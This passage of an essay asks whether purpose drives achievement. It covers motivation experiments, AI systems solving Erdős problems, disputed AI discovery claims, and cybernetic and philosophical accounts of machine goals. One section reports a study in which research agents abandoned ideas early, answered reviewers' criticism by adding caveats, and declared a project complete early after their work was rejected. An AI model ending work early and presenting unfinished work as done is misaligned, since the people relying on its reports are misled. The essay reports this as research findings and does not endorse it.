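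About 65% of those invited took part. The researchers compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, so that keener employees being more likely to accept would not skew the results. The invitation raised the share of employees leaving each year by 2.8 percentage points, from 13.2%. It also lowered the share whose managers rated them below the expected standard by 2.6 points, from 10.4%. About half of that improvement came from poor performers leaving, and half from people doing better in the same job. The share of employees earning performance bonuses rose by 3.4 points, but two-thirds of this rise came from changes in who stayed.

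The trial also shows that a survey of purpose could be misleading. Before the experiment, the company could only compare employees who had chosen to attend with those who had not. Top performers were more likely to attend, and attendees were more likely to stay, so the workshop seemed to help keep people. The randomised comparison showed that the workshop caused some people to leave. Many of the long-term studies in the last section could have a similar problem.

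These results suggest that reflecting on one's own purpose can modestly improve work. They don't show whether this works better than a purpose from outside, because no group of employees received the company's mission instead. Having colleagues listen to one's life story for a whole day might also help for reasons other than purpose.

### When somebody else supplies the purpose

Other people supplied the purpose in these experiments. Chandler and Kapelner wrote the story about tumour cells, and a manager brought the scholarship student to meet the callers. People still worked more, so a purpose does not have to come from within to motivate someone, at least for a few hours or weeks.

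A defender of the contention can reply that these purposes were only partly external. Most people already want cancer patients to recover, so an experimenter who mentions tumours connects a dull task to something they care about. Grant's finding about new callers fits this reply, because the callers' existing values made a difference. The Lego experiment fits it less well, since nobody was already attached to the figures, and Ariely and colleagues argue that an objective can make work feel meaningful even if workers don't care about it. If the reply is right, a person's existing wants matter more than who supplied the purpose, as with the mathematics student.

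Most of these purposes were also instrumental. The workers labelled cells to help researchers, and the ninth graders studied so that they could later do some good. The experiments show that people will do more of a dull task when it serves another end they value, but provide little evidence about work people do for its own sake.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, holds that people have three innate psychological needs. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, competence is the experience of being effective, and relatedness is the experience of being connected to others. The theory does not treat particular purposes as innate.

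Autonomy in this sense does not require independence. A child might practise the piano at first to avoid a scolding, then because skipping practice makes her feel guilty, and later because she thinks music is worth the trouble. Deci and Ryan call this process internalisation. Someone else can start it, and the final reason can still be the child's own. They distinguish even this last stage from intrinsic motivation, in which she plays because playing itself is rewarding. (Machine-learning researchers use "intrinsic motivation" for a reward computed inside a program, which need not involve any such experience.)

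### Rewards that weaken interest

In 1971, Deci tested whether paying people for an activity they already enjoy gives them a second reason to do it without weakening the first. He gave 24 students a puzzle made of blocks. In the middle of each of three sessions, he left the room for eight minutes, and the students could continue with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. Half of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved, but only in the second session.

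In the third session, the students he had paid spent about 50 seconds less of their free time on the puzzle than in the first, while the students he never paid spent about 28 seconds more. The difference suggested that money weakened interest, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a clearer effect in 1973. They chose 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children drew after an adult promised them a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star, some got the certificate as a surprise, and some got nothing. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out during free play. Children who had expected a certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for children who got nothing and 18.1% for those who got a surprise certificate.

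The surprise group received the same certificate, so the certificate itself didn't put anyone off drawing. Expecting it seems to have led children to see drawing as something they did to get a prize, and the prize was no longer available.

Psychologists argued for years about how generally rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. In 1994, Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards usually do not. They found harm only when people expected a tangible reward for doing a task, however well they did it. In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found wider harm. People who expected a reward for taking part later spent 0.4 standard deviations less free time on the activity. If the scores are normally distributed, the average rewarded person would spend less free time on it than about 66% of unrewarded people. Rewards for doing well also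 reduced free-time activity, by 0.28 standard deviations, while praise increased it.

The two teams disagreed partly because they had pooled results from different kinds of task. Deci and his colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with boring ones, and a reward cannot destroy interest that nobody had. In 2001, Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce separated the two and found that rewards increased motivation for boring tasks. For interesting tasks, they agreed that a tangible reward can do harm if people get it regardless of how well they do, as with a certificate for taking part. But they maintained, against Deci's team, that rewards for success, such as a prize for the best drawing, can preserve or increase interest.

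This research supports a distinction between final and instrumental ends in people's behavior. Adding an outside reason can weaken a final end, which may be why West Point cadets with strong motives of both kinds did worse. But outside influence does not always have this effect. The children stayed interested after praise and surprise rewards, and the mathematics student came to love her subject despite years of pressure.

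### Quality, quantity and major achievements

Interest could matter a lot for achievement even if purpose in general matters only a little. In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford pooled 183 samples, with more than 212,000 people, from school, work and physical activities. After correction for measurement error, intrinsic motivation had a correlation with performance of about 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the type of study. This is generally stronger than the correlation of about 0.2 for grit. The correlation held with or without incentives, but it was weaker when the incentives were tied directly to performance.

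When compared together, intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of work, and incentives better predicted its quantity. This makes sense because an employer can count packed boxes and pay for each one, which is harder to do with good ideas.

Much of this evidence has the same weakness as the surveys of purpose, because the researchers usually measured people's interest rather than assigning it. Chandler and Kapelner did assign a purpose and found the opposite pattern: people labeled more images but were not reliably more accurate. The results are compatible if wanting to help cancer researchers keeps people going without making the clicking more interesting.

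In 1985, Teresa Amabile tested whether thinking about different reasons for writing affects creativity. She asked some of 72 young writers to rank reasons such as money and public recognition, and others to rank reasons such as the pleasure of self-expression. A control group read an unrelated story. Everyone then wrote a short poem, and experienced poets judged how creative the poems were without knowing which group each writer was in. The writers who had thought about money and recognition wrote less creative poems than the control group. Those who had thought about the pleasures of writing did no better than the control group, perhaps because they already wrote for those reasons.

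Writing a short poem is a much smaller task than proving a theorem over seven years. The Lego figures took about ten minutes each, and the most persistent image labeller worked for just over two and a half hours. The longer studies found the clearest gains among underachieving students and employees whom managers had rated below standard. Strong performers may already have had enough purpose, or purpose may do little for them, and these experiments can't distinguish the two. Chandler and Kapelner expected their results to apply to other short-term work, but not to long-term decisions such as choosing an occupation.

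## What machines have achieved on goals set by people

In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. If Boden was right, it didn't matter to the systems whether they succeeded. Nobody has tested what people achieve with no purpose at all, because such people are hard to find, and machines may be the closest substitute.

A proof produced by a machine is awkward for anyone who believes both that purpose drives achievement and that machines have no purpose of their own. They could argue that purpose drives achievement only in people, or that the purpose behind the proof belonged to the people who built and used the machine. Whether the second answer works depends on who chose the problem, who found the method, and who decided that the result was worth having.

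### Sixty-eight questions from Paul Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. AI systems had solved some of them by the summer of 2026, but many of those were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. So the research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the hardest and most interesting of the 652 that were still open. He chose 68, and a human who solved any of them would be able to publish the solution in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) admit that the selection was "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of both Bloom and Erdős.

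Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results of five AI models on a set of mathematics problems. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two problems, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

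One of those three was problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and its 16 possible selections (counting the empty one) give 16 different sums. So does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest member, N, can be in a set of n numbers. He conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 had brought N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that there is no such fraction: for any ε > 0, however small, there are sets with

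N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ.

Nobody told Astra how to do this, or even that the conjecture was false. Its answer to problem 74, one of the two it settled within the official budget, was also the opposite of what Erdős and his co-authors had expected.

Bloom has since rewritten the argument for problem 1 in terms of lattices, which he finds more natural. He and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have only begun to understand the ideas in the five solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems on the list had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI that month.

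### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release consisted of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that OpenAI has not made public. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026), a Polish report, says that OpenAI's staff chose which results to publish.

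The 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family can contain several proofs of the same result. OpenAI also left out results that its staff found less interesting. Dividing 722 by 4,000 therefore does not give a success rate.

Many of the proofs, including proofs of Erdős problems that Epoch AI links to, come with a Lean version that a computer can check. OpenAI says that some of the proofs without one may contain errors. A fixed procedure produced most of the results, but not two of the boldest claims, one about the Riemann zeta function and one about a special case of the Hodge conjecture. A person also edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read. The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

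In a lecture earlier in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that most evidence about AI in mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. He said that companies announced successes but not failures, and that outsiders could not tell how much human experts had steered the search. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from August, had the first problem. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release does give the number of problems, but OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders still cannot tell how much experts steered the search. Epoch AI's benchmark is stronger evidence that a machine can find a method without human guidance, although it covers far fewer results.

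### The enzyme discovery credited to Claude

Discoveries in biology are harder to judge, because no program can check them line by line. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running on its model Claude had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery" on their own. The company's scientists had asked them to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic thought the pattern might point to a new way of editing genes.

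Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes since 2022, when he first came across them in viruses that infect bacteria. His team had not published the work, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes with Claude while using it as an assistant. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished *New York Times* investigation, describes messages and other documents that seem to confirm how heavily he used Claude in his research.

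Mestre suspects that Anthropic used his conversations to train later models. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre concedes that he can't be sure, since people in his field do similar work and "coincidences happen". Without a record of what the agents did, outsiders cannot tell whether they found the pattern independently or had help from his work.

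Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes and gave the agents five examples to start from, but let the agents decide what counted as interesting. The agents therefore had more freedom than Astra, which worked on a fixed conjecture.

Other biologists doubt that the pattern is a discovery. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article that quotes a widely shared objection that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic does not yet know what this one does. The dispute would probably have been smaller if the task had come with a clear test of success, as the one in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* did. The company picked 15 targets, and Claude designed proteins to stick to them. Two outside companies made and tested the designs, which worked for 14 of the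 targets.

### Research without a clear test of success

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project without being told what a good answer would look like. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

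The agents did all of the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first ideas also resembled those of the human authors. But both of the agents' papers were poor, and the reviewers gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents struggled partly because they gave up on good ideas too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When other AI systems reviewed their work and found serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and made smaller claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

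This behavior could suggest a lack of purpose. A doctoral student who cared about the question would probably not hand in a paper she thought was bad while she still had most of her budget. Research on grit suggests that a lasting aim helps people with persistence more than with ability, and these agents seemed to lack persistence.

There are other explanations, though. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudged how much they could do in an hour because they had learned from text by people, who work far more slowly. The researchers also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a program that restarted the model whenever it stopped early. The model used its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, but it made many of the same mistakes and still contributed nothing new. The restarts should have helped more if a lack of persistence had been the main problem. Poor judgement about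 which experiments to run fits both results better.

Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. The team acknowledges that some of its leading members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the failures were obvious, and the AI reviewers had spotted many of the same flaws.

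### Whether a result is an achievement

The disproof of problem 1 is an intellectual result, but it may not be an achievement, or it may not be Astra's achievement. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argued that an achievement has two parts, a product and a difficult process that competently causes it. On her account, winning the lottery is not an achievement because the process isn't difficult, and neither is stumbling on an answer by accident after years of struggle, because the struggle did not competently cause the answer.

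Astra does fairly well on competence. It disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts, with essentially the same argument both times, and settled problem 74 in all six attempts. These results are very unlikely to be luck. Bradford also thought competence involves understanding how one's actions bring about the result. Astra wrote out every step in a form a computer could check. This is some evidence of understanding, but a critic could say it only shows skill with symbols.

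Difficulty is more of a problem, because Bradford explained it in terms of effort. The conjecture had defeated mathematicians for 95 years, but that doesn't settle whether Astra made an effort. Its successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384 and took 27 and 84 hours. Astra made plenty of effort if that means using a lot of resources on a search that might fail, but there is no clear sign of effort in the sense of exercising the will, such as forcing oneself to go on when one would rather stop. Bradford thought achievements are valuable largely because they exercise the will and reason, so on her view even a perfect proof could lack most of what makes a human achievement admirable.

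In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that when machines take over the skilled part of a job, people have less to claim as their own achievement. They modelled this "achievement gap" on the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm but no person seems fully to blame.

It is hard to credit any person with achieving the disproof of problem 1. Erdős posed the problem but believed the opposite answer. Bloom put it on the list and Epoch AI paid for the computing, but neither needed any idea of how to solve it. OpenAI's engineers built a system that could solve it, which is an achievement of its own, but they could have done that without hearing of the problem. Bloom probably has the best claim to an achievement now, because he has worked out a better way to understand the proof.

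None of these people contributed a step of the argument, so it's hard to say they share the achievement the way masons and architects share the credit for a cathedral. Each mason and architect contributes something that helps the building stand. If Astra can't achieve anything either, then the disproof of a famous conjecture was nobody's achievement. That isn't a contradiction, but it makes the result harder to explain by the purposes of the people around the machine.

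Danaher and Nyholm's conclusion is also less gloomy if people can move to work that machines don't do. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures how well a system solves problems, not how well it finds them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says discovering the right lemma to prove is often much harder for him than proving it.

### Human purpose in the text, the problem and the standard

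People were still involved in every case, as a comparison of the three roles makes clear.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who found the method | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1 | Erdős posed it, Bloom selected it | Astra | A proof checker (validity), Bloom (interest) |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | OpenAI | OpenAI's model, with unknown guidance from prompts | A proof checker in many cases (validity), OpenAI's staff (significance) |
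| Enzyme pattern | Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family | Claude agents, perhaps with help from Mestre's work | Anthropic's scientists, whom other biologists dispute |
| AI research papers | The authors of the original papers | Claude agents | The same authors, who rejected both papers |

The training text is one possible reason to think that the purpose behind these results was always human. Astra learned mathematics from papers that people wrote for their own reasons, and Epoch AI gave it another 476,000 papers to consult. After OpenAI's August announcement, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

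The benchmark problems had no known solution in August 2026, so Astra can't have copied one. It may well have combined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too. A text can pass on its author's methods without passing on the author's purpose. A burglar may learn to pick locks from a locksmith's manual, but the locksmith's honest intentions don't explain the burglary. Similarly, those papers explain much of what Astra knew, but not why it worked on problem 1.

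The choice of problem is a much better explanation. Astra worked on problem 1 because Bloom had listed it and Epoch AI ran the model on every problem on his list. People also set the task in the other three cases, even when they left the agents a good deal of freedom, as Anthropic's scientists did.

However, people also do much of their best work on problems that others chose. If the mathematics student had disproved Erdős's conjecture, she too would have got the problem from him, but nobody would conclude that the purpose behind her proof was his. Unlike Astra, she could have turned the problem down or dropped it for a better one. Astra had no other task to choose, and the set-up kept it working until it found a proof or ran out of budget. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents had some choice within the question they were given and used it to settle for something easier.

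The standard of success is perhaps the part that depends most on people. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the result matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes another set of open problems, says that Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to rank how significant each result would be. Companies also put their standards into prompts. Willison quotes one in which Anthropic told Claude that "we want proper research to find genuinely hard findings". The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could apply a standard well enough to reject their own papers, but it was the standard of an academic conference.

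People supplied the main aim in each of these cases and made the final judgment of the results. But in the clearest case, problem 1, they did not supply the method, which had been missing since 1931. Anyone who thinks Astra has no purpose of its own therefore cannot also hold that solving a hard problem takes a mind with its own purpose, which is a strong version of the claim that purpose drives achievement. They can still hold a weaker version, that somebody has to want the answer.

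Even the weaker version is not strictly true of proofs. A simple program could list every possible proof in order of length and eventually prove every provable theorem, without anyone wanting any of the proofs. But most of them would be trivial, and the program would take far too long to reach anything like the disproof of problem 1. In practice, finding such a proof takes a goal-directed search like Astra's, whoever the goal belongs to.

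## Whether a machine's goal belongs to its designer

The argument over whose goal a machine pursues began in the 1940s with work on weapons. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one. This idea became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

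### Defining purpose by feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted a single analysis of purpose for machines, animals and people. They looked only at how outside events affect an object and how it changes its surroundings, ignoring its inner structure. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and sorted it by asking four questions in turn, going on to the next only when the answer was yes.

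| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a torpedo with a motor | Passive: a thrown stone |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a person reaching for a glass of water | Purposeless: a clock |
| Do signals from the goal guide the behaviour while it is going on? | With feedback: a target-seeking torpedo | Without feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
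| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following whatever attracts it |

They also ranked predictions by difficulty. A cat chasing a mouse only has to foresee the mouse's path, but someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They thought part of the gap between people and other mammals might be that people can make harder predictions.

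"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a torpedo, this means hitting the ship. The paper admits that its definition of purposeful behaviour is vague, but keeps the concept because it is useful.

The most precise part of their account is negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal controls what it does next. Suppose a torpedo measures the angle between its heading and the direction of a ship, turns back by k times that angle, and measures again. If the direction of the ship stays the same, an error of e degrees becomes

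(1 − k) × e.

With k = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5, and the torpedo settles on its course. With k = 2.5, the torpedo overcorrects. The error goes from 10 degrees to 15 on the other side, then to 22.5 on the first side, and the torpedo swings wider each time until it misses.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed that something similar happens to people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain behind the brainstem. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further from side to side as it gets closer, and he spills the water. They suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in purposeful movement.

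Many scientists distrusted explanations by purpose because these seemed to make a future event, such as hitting the ship, the cause of the torpedo's present movements. This account also removes that difficulty, because a torpedo guided by negative feedback responds only to signals it has already received from the ship.

### What "intrinsically purposeful" meant

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought only some machines are purposeful. They said that although an engineer designs a clock for a purpose, its movement is not directed towards a final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. They called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

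One machine can contain both kinds of mechanism. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, describes a water clock that Ktesibios designed in Alexandria in the third century BC. The clock needed a steady flow of water, so a mechanism kept the water in its supply vessel at a constant level, much as the float and valve in a toilet tank do. By the 1943 definition, this mechanism had a goal, but the clock it supplied did not.

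"Intrinsically" therefore distinguishes a torpedo from a gun, but it does not show that the torpedo's purpose belongs to the torpedo, which is the sense that matters to the contention. A navy wanted to sink ships and built a machine that finds them. The torpedo's purpose can be built into its workings and still be derived from the navy's.

### Taylor's torpedo on a cable

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked nearly every step of this account. He noted that, by the account's definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it. "Correlation" was no stricter, because in its ordinary sense it means only that two things stand in some relation, and nearly everything ends up in some relation to something else.

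He also described a torpedo that a ship drags by a cable attached to its nose. It eventually hits the ship, and the cable pulls it back into line when something pushes it aside, but nobody would call it purposeful. Rosenblueth and his co-authors could exclude this torpedo as passive, since the ship supplies the energy. But they couldn't do so if the torpedo had a small motor and the cable only steered it.

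He also objected that people can pursue things that don't exist. An alchemist who looks for the philosopher's stone has a purpose, but no signals come from the stone, and he can never reach any relation to it.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver.

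Whether the goal belongs to the car or to its designer may make very little difference to predicting where the car will go. But two human drivers could steer a car along the same path to kill a man, one out of hatred and the other because somebody else paid them to. Killing him is a final end for the first driver and an instrumental end for the second. The car's path doesn't show either driver's reason, nor does it show whether a machine has a reason at all.

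In 1950, Philosophy of Science printed Taylor's criticism, the reply and his rejoinder in a single issue. In the rejoinder, Taylor proposed that to have a purpose, an agent has to want something and believe, at least tacitly, that its behaviour will help bring it about. He added that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are, which is hard to fit into a theory that starts from what an observer can see.

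His definition works well for the alchemist, who wants the stone and believes it exists. It doesn't settle the question about machines, though, because people disagree about whether a machine could have wants and beliefs.

### Jonas on missing the target

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas objected that if a goal is only a final condition, any state in which a process ends becomes its goal. Running down would then be the goal of a clock, and death would be the goal of an animal's life.

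A cyberneticist can answer this part of the criticism. A clock that is running down does not correct its course towards stopping, and if someone winds it, it runs for longer. Animals have many feedback mechanisms that work against death, such as shivering when they are cold. The objection therefore succeeds against the broad definition of a goal, but not against the narrower idea of behaviour under negative feedback.

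Jonas's other point, that serving a purpose is different from having one, is much harder to answer. When a torpedo misses a ship, the people who fired it have failed to get what they wanted, but the torpedo has not failed at any goal of its own.

He used the comparison with the patient to make this point. The patient's feedback mechanism is faulty, but he still has the purpose of drinking, which is why spilling the water frustrates him. If purpose were just working feedback, damage to the feedback should damage the purpose too. On this reading, the torpedo is more like the patient's arm than the patient himself, because somebody uses each of them to try to get something.

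There is also a partial answer from cybernetics. The patient's thirst is part of a feedback system that regulates the water in his body. After he spills the glass he is still thirsty, so he may ask for a straw or for someone to hold the glass. The torpedo has no such system above its steering mechanism. But an engineer could build a machine that notices when one method has failed and tries others, as Astra did when it searched for proofs. Such a machine would behave more like the patient than like his arm.

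But adding levels of control does not obviously make the top-level goal matter to the machine. Boden later raised the same objection about AlphaGo. Jonas argued that goals matter to living things, unlike machines, because of metabolism, the constant activity by which living things keep themselves in existence.

In *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Carl Sachs agreed with Jonas that cybernetics did not explain purpose in nature. Jonas thought that we know purpose is real from our own experience of being alive, not from scientific explanation. But Sachs argued that science can explain purpose, using later work on how living things organise themselves.

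### Two simulated agents with the same behaviour

A more recent argument against judging purpose by behaviour comes from a computer simulation. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compared simple artificial agents, or animats, that had evolved to perform the same task. Each animat could move left or right as blocks fell one at a time, and it gained fitness by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3.

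Each animat's "brain" had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, all of which could only be on or off. The brains started with no connections. Fifty separate populations then went through 60,000 generations of mutation and selection, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake.

In seven of these 13 animats, signals travelled only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other six, some connections ran in loops, so elements inside the brain could affect each other. An observer might say that both kinds are trying to catch small blocks, and this accurately describes their behaviour.

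Both kinds also meet the 1943 definition. Even when no signals loop inside the brain, the animat gets feedback through the world, because after each move its sensors register the block in a different position, and it moves again.

Albantakis argued that a goal can be meaningful to a system only if the system exists as a unit, separate from its environment. To measure this, she used Φ (phi), roughly the least information a system loses when divided into parts. A brain in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. She described such a brain as a cascade of switches around which any boundary would be arbitrary. In one of the looped brains, two hidden elements constrained each other and formed a tiny unit with a Φ above zero.

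She concluded only that goal-directed behaviour is not enough to show that an agent has goals of its own. She did not conclude that the looped animat has goals. Its two-element unit has at most three mechanisms, enough perhaps to distinguish "this way" from "that way", and she thought real goals would need an enormous number.

The argument depends on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that uses Φ to determine what counts as a single conscious thing. The theory is highly contentious, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. Adrien Doerig and colleagues had argued in 2019 that such theories cannot be tested, because a large enough forward-only network can reproduce whatever a looped network does. Albantakis accepts that any task could in principle have a forward-only solution, but she found that a harder version of the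 block task led to more integrated brains.

Without the theory, the simulation still shows that two agents with differently organised brains can perform a task equally well, but we have no reason to think that loops, rather than some other feature, make a goal an agent's own.

The simulation also raises the question of where goals come from. The animats' brains evolved by selection and nobody designed them, but Albantakis chose the criterion for which animats would reproduce.

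### Sartre's paper-knife

The best-known argument from origins compares people with a paper-knife. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, a 1945 lecture in Paris, the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre pointed out that a craftsman knows what a paper-knife is for and how to produce it before he makes one. Sartre said that the knife's essence, meaning what it is and what it is for, comes before its existence.

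Sartre, an atheist, thought the reverse is true of people. No craftsman had an idea of human beings in advance, so a person first exists and only later becomes something through what they choose and do.

Sartre's argument seems to help the contention, since it sharply separates people from the things they make. But the contention also says that human beings have an inherent sense of purpose, and Sartre denied that they have any given purpose. Anyone who uses his argument against machines has to give up at least the strongest version of that claim. They can keep a weaker version, that nearly everyone might *feel* that life has a direction, as the surveys suggest, because nearly everyone makes choices and commits to them.

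Many religious people face the opposite difficulty, because they believe that God created people for a purpose and that human life therefore has an inherent one. On this view, people resemble Sartre's paper-knife in that their maker had a purpose in mind. A believer can still say that God gave people the freedom to accept or reject this purpose. If so, a purpose that comes from a maker can also become one's own, and someone who claims that this could never happen to a machine needs a further argument.

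The idea that people start with nothing is also doubtful. A newborn baby is already hungry, and will soon want company. Sartre could reply that hunger doesn't become a purpose until a person acts on it, and that a hunger striker refuses to. That is a fair reply, but it makes what people do with their wants matter more than who made them.

The comparison also fits some machines better than others. The designer of a thermostat knows exactly what it will do, but the developers of a language model have only a general idea of a helpful assistant, and Sartre's craftsman knew much more than that about his product. Still, the developers' failure to foresee a goal does not mean that the model chose it.

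### Dennett's survival robot

In the 1980s, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against the idea that people, if they have no maker, are the only source of their own ends. He asked readers to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by hibernating in a capsule. The capsule needs energy and protection for hundreds of years. A fixed site might become dangerous, so the sleeper decides to put the capsule inside a large robot that can move.

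The sleeper can't give the robot instructions along the way. It has to find its own energy, notice threats and plan for situations its builder never imagined. Other people may have built robots for the same reason, so it may have to compete with those robots for fuel, or cooperate with them when that works better. It will need many goals that nobody gave it. But all of them exist because the sleeper wanted to survive, so it is natural to say the robot's goals are only derived from the sleeper's.

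Dennett then applied the same reasoning to people. The British biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals as survival machines for their genes. Genes that happened to build bodies good at surviving and reproducing became more common, and human wants are a product of this process. If the robot's ends are derived because it exists to preserve its passenger, then human ends are also derived, because our bodies exist to preserve our genes.

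Dennett wrote in *Postscript, 1994* that the biology behind this suggestion was not even controversial, and that he was dumbfounded when other philosophers dismissed it as too radical. He thought that human purposes are both real and derived, and that a robot's could be too.

Dennett used a simpler machine to argue that what goes on inside a device doesn't determine what its states are about. An American vending machine accepts quarters. If someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, it will accept that coin too. Accepting the Panamanian coin was a mistake in the United States but is correct in Panama, because people have given the machine a different job, even though nothing inside it has changed. He thought that what our thoughts are about also depends on the jobs that evolution selected our brains to do.

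Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends the contrast that Dennett rejects. A person who wrongly believes there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly displays 22°C has malfunctioned without being mistaken about anything, because its display is about temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer because they learn statistical patterns in text, and concludes that they can't be morally responsible for what they write.

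This contrast concerns whether a thought means something to the thinker, not how the thinker came to exist, so evolution does not refute it. Keshet's case that language models are like the thermometer is less secure. He describes their training as predicting the next word fragment in human text, and says that models do not generate their own text during training. That is true only of the first stage, since later training often rewards a model's own answers. This later training doesn't show that a model's words mean anything to it, but a description of the first stage can't rule that out.

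### Whether natural selection is a designer

The obvious reply to Dennett is that evolution doesn't want anything. The sleeper builds a robot in the hope of seeing the twenty-fifth century, but genes have no hopes and natural selection has no plan. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made this objection in *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (1996), arguing that only minds have purposes, so natural selection has none from which ours could be derived.

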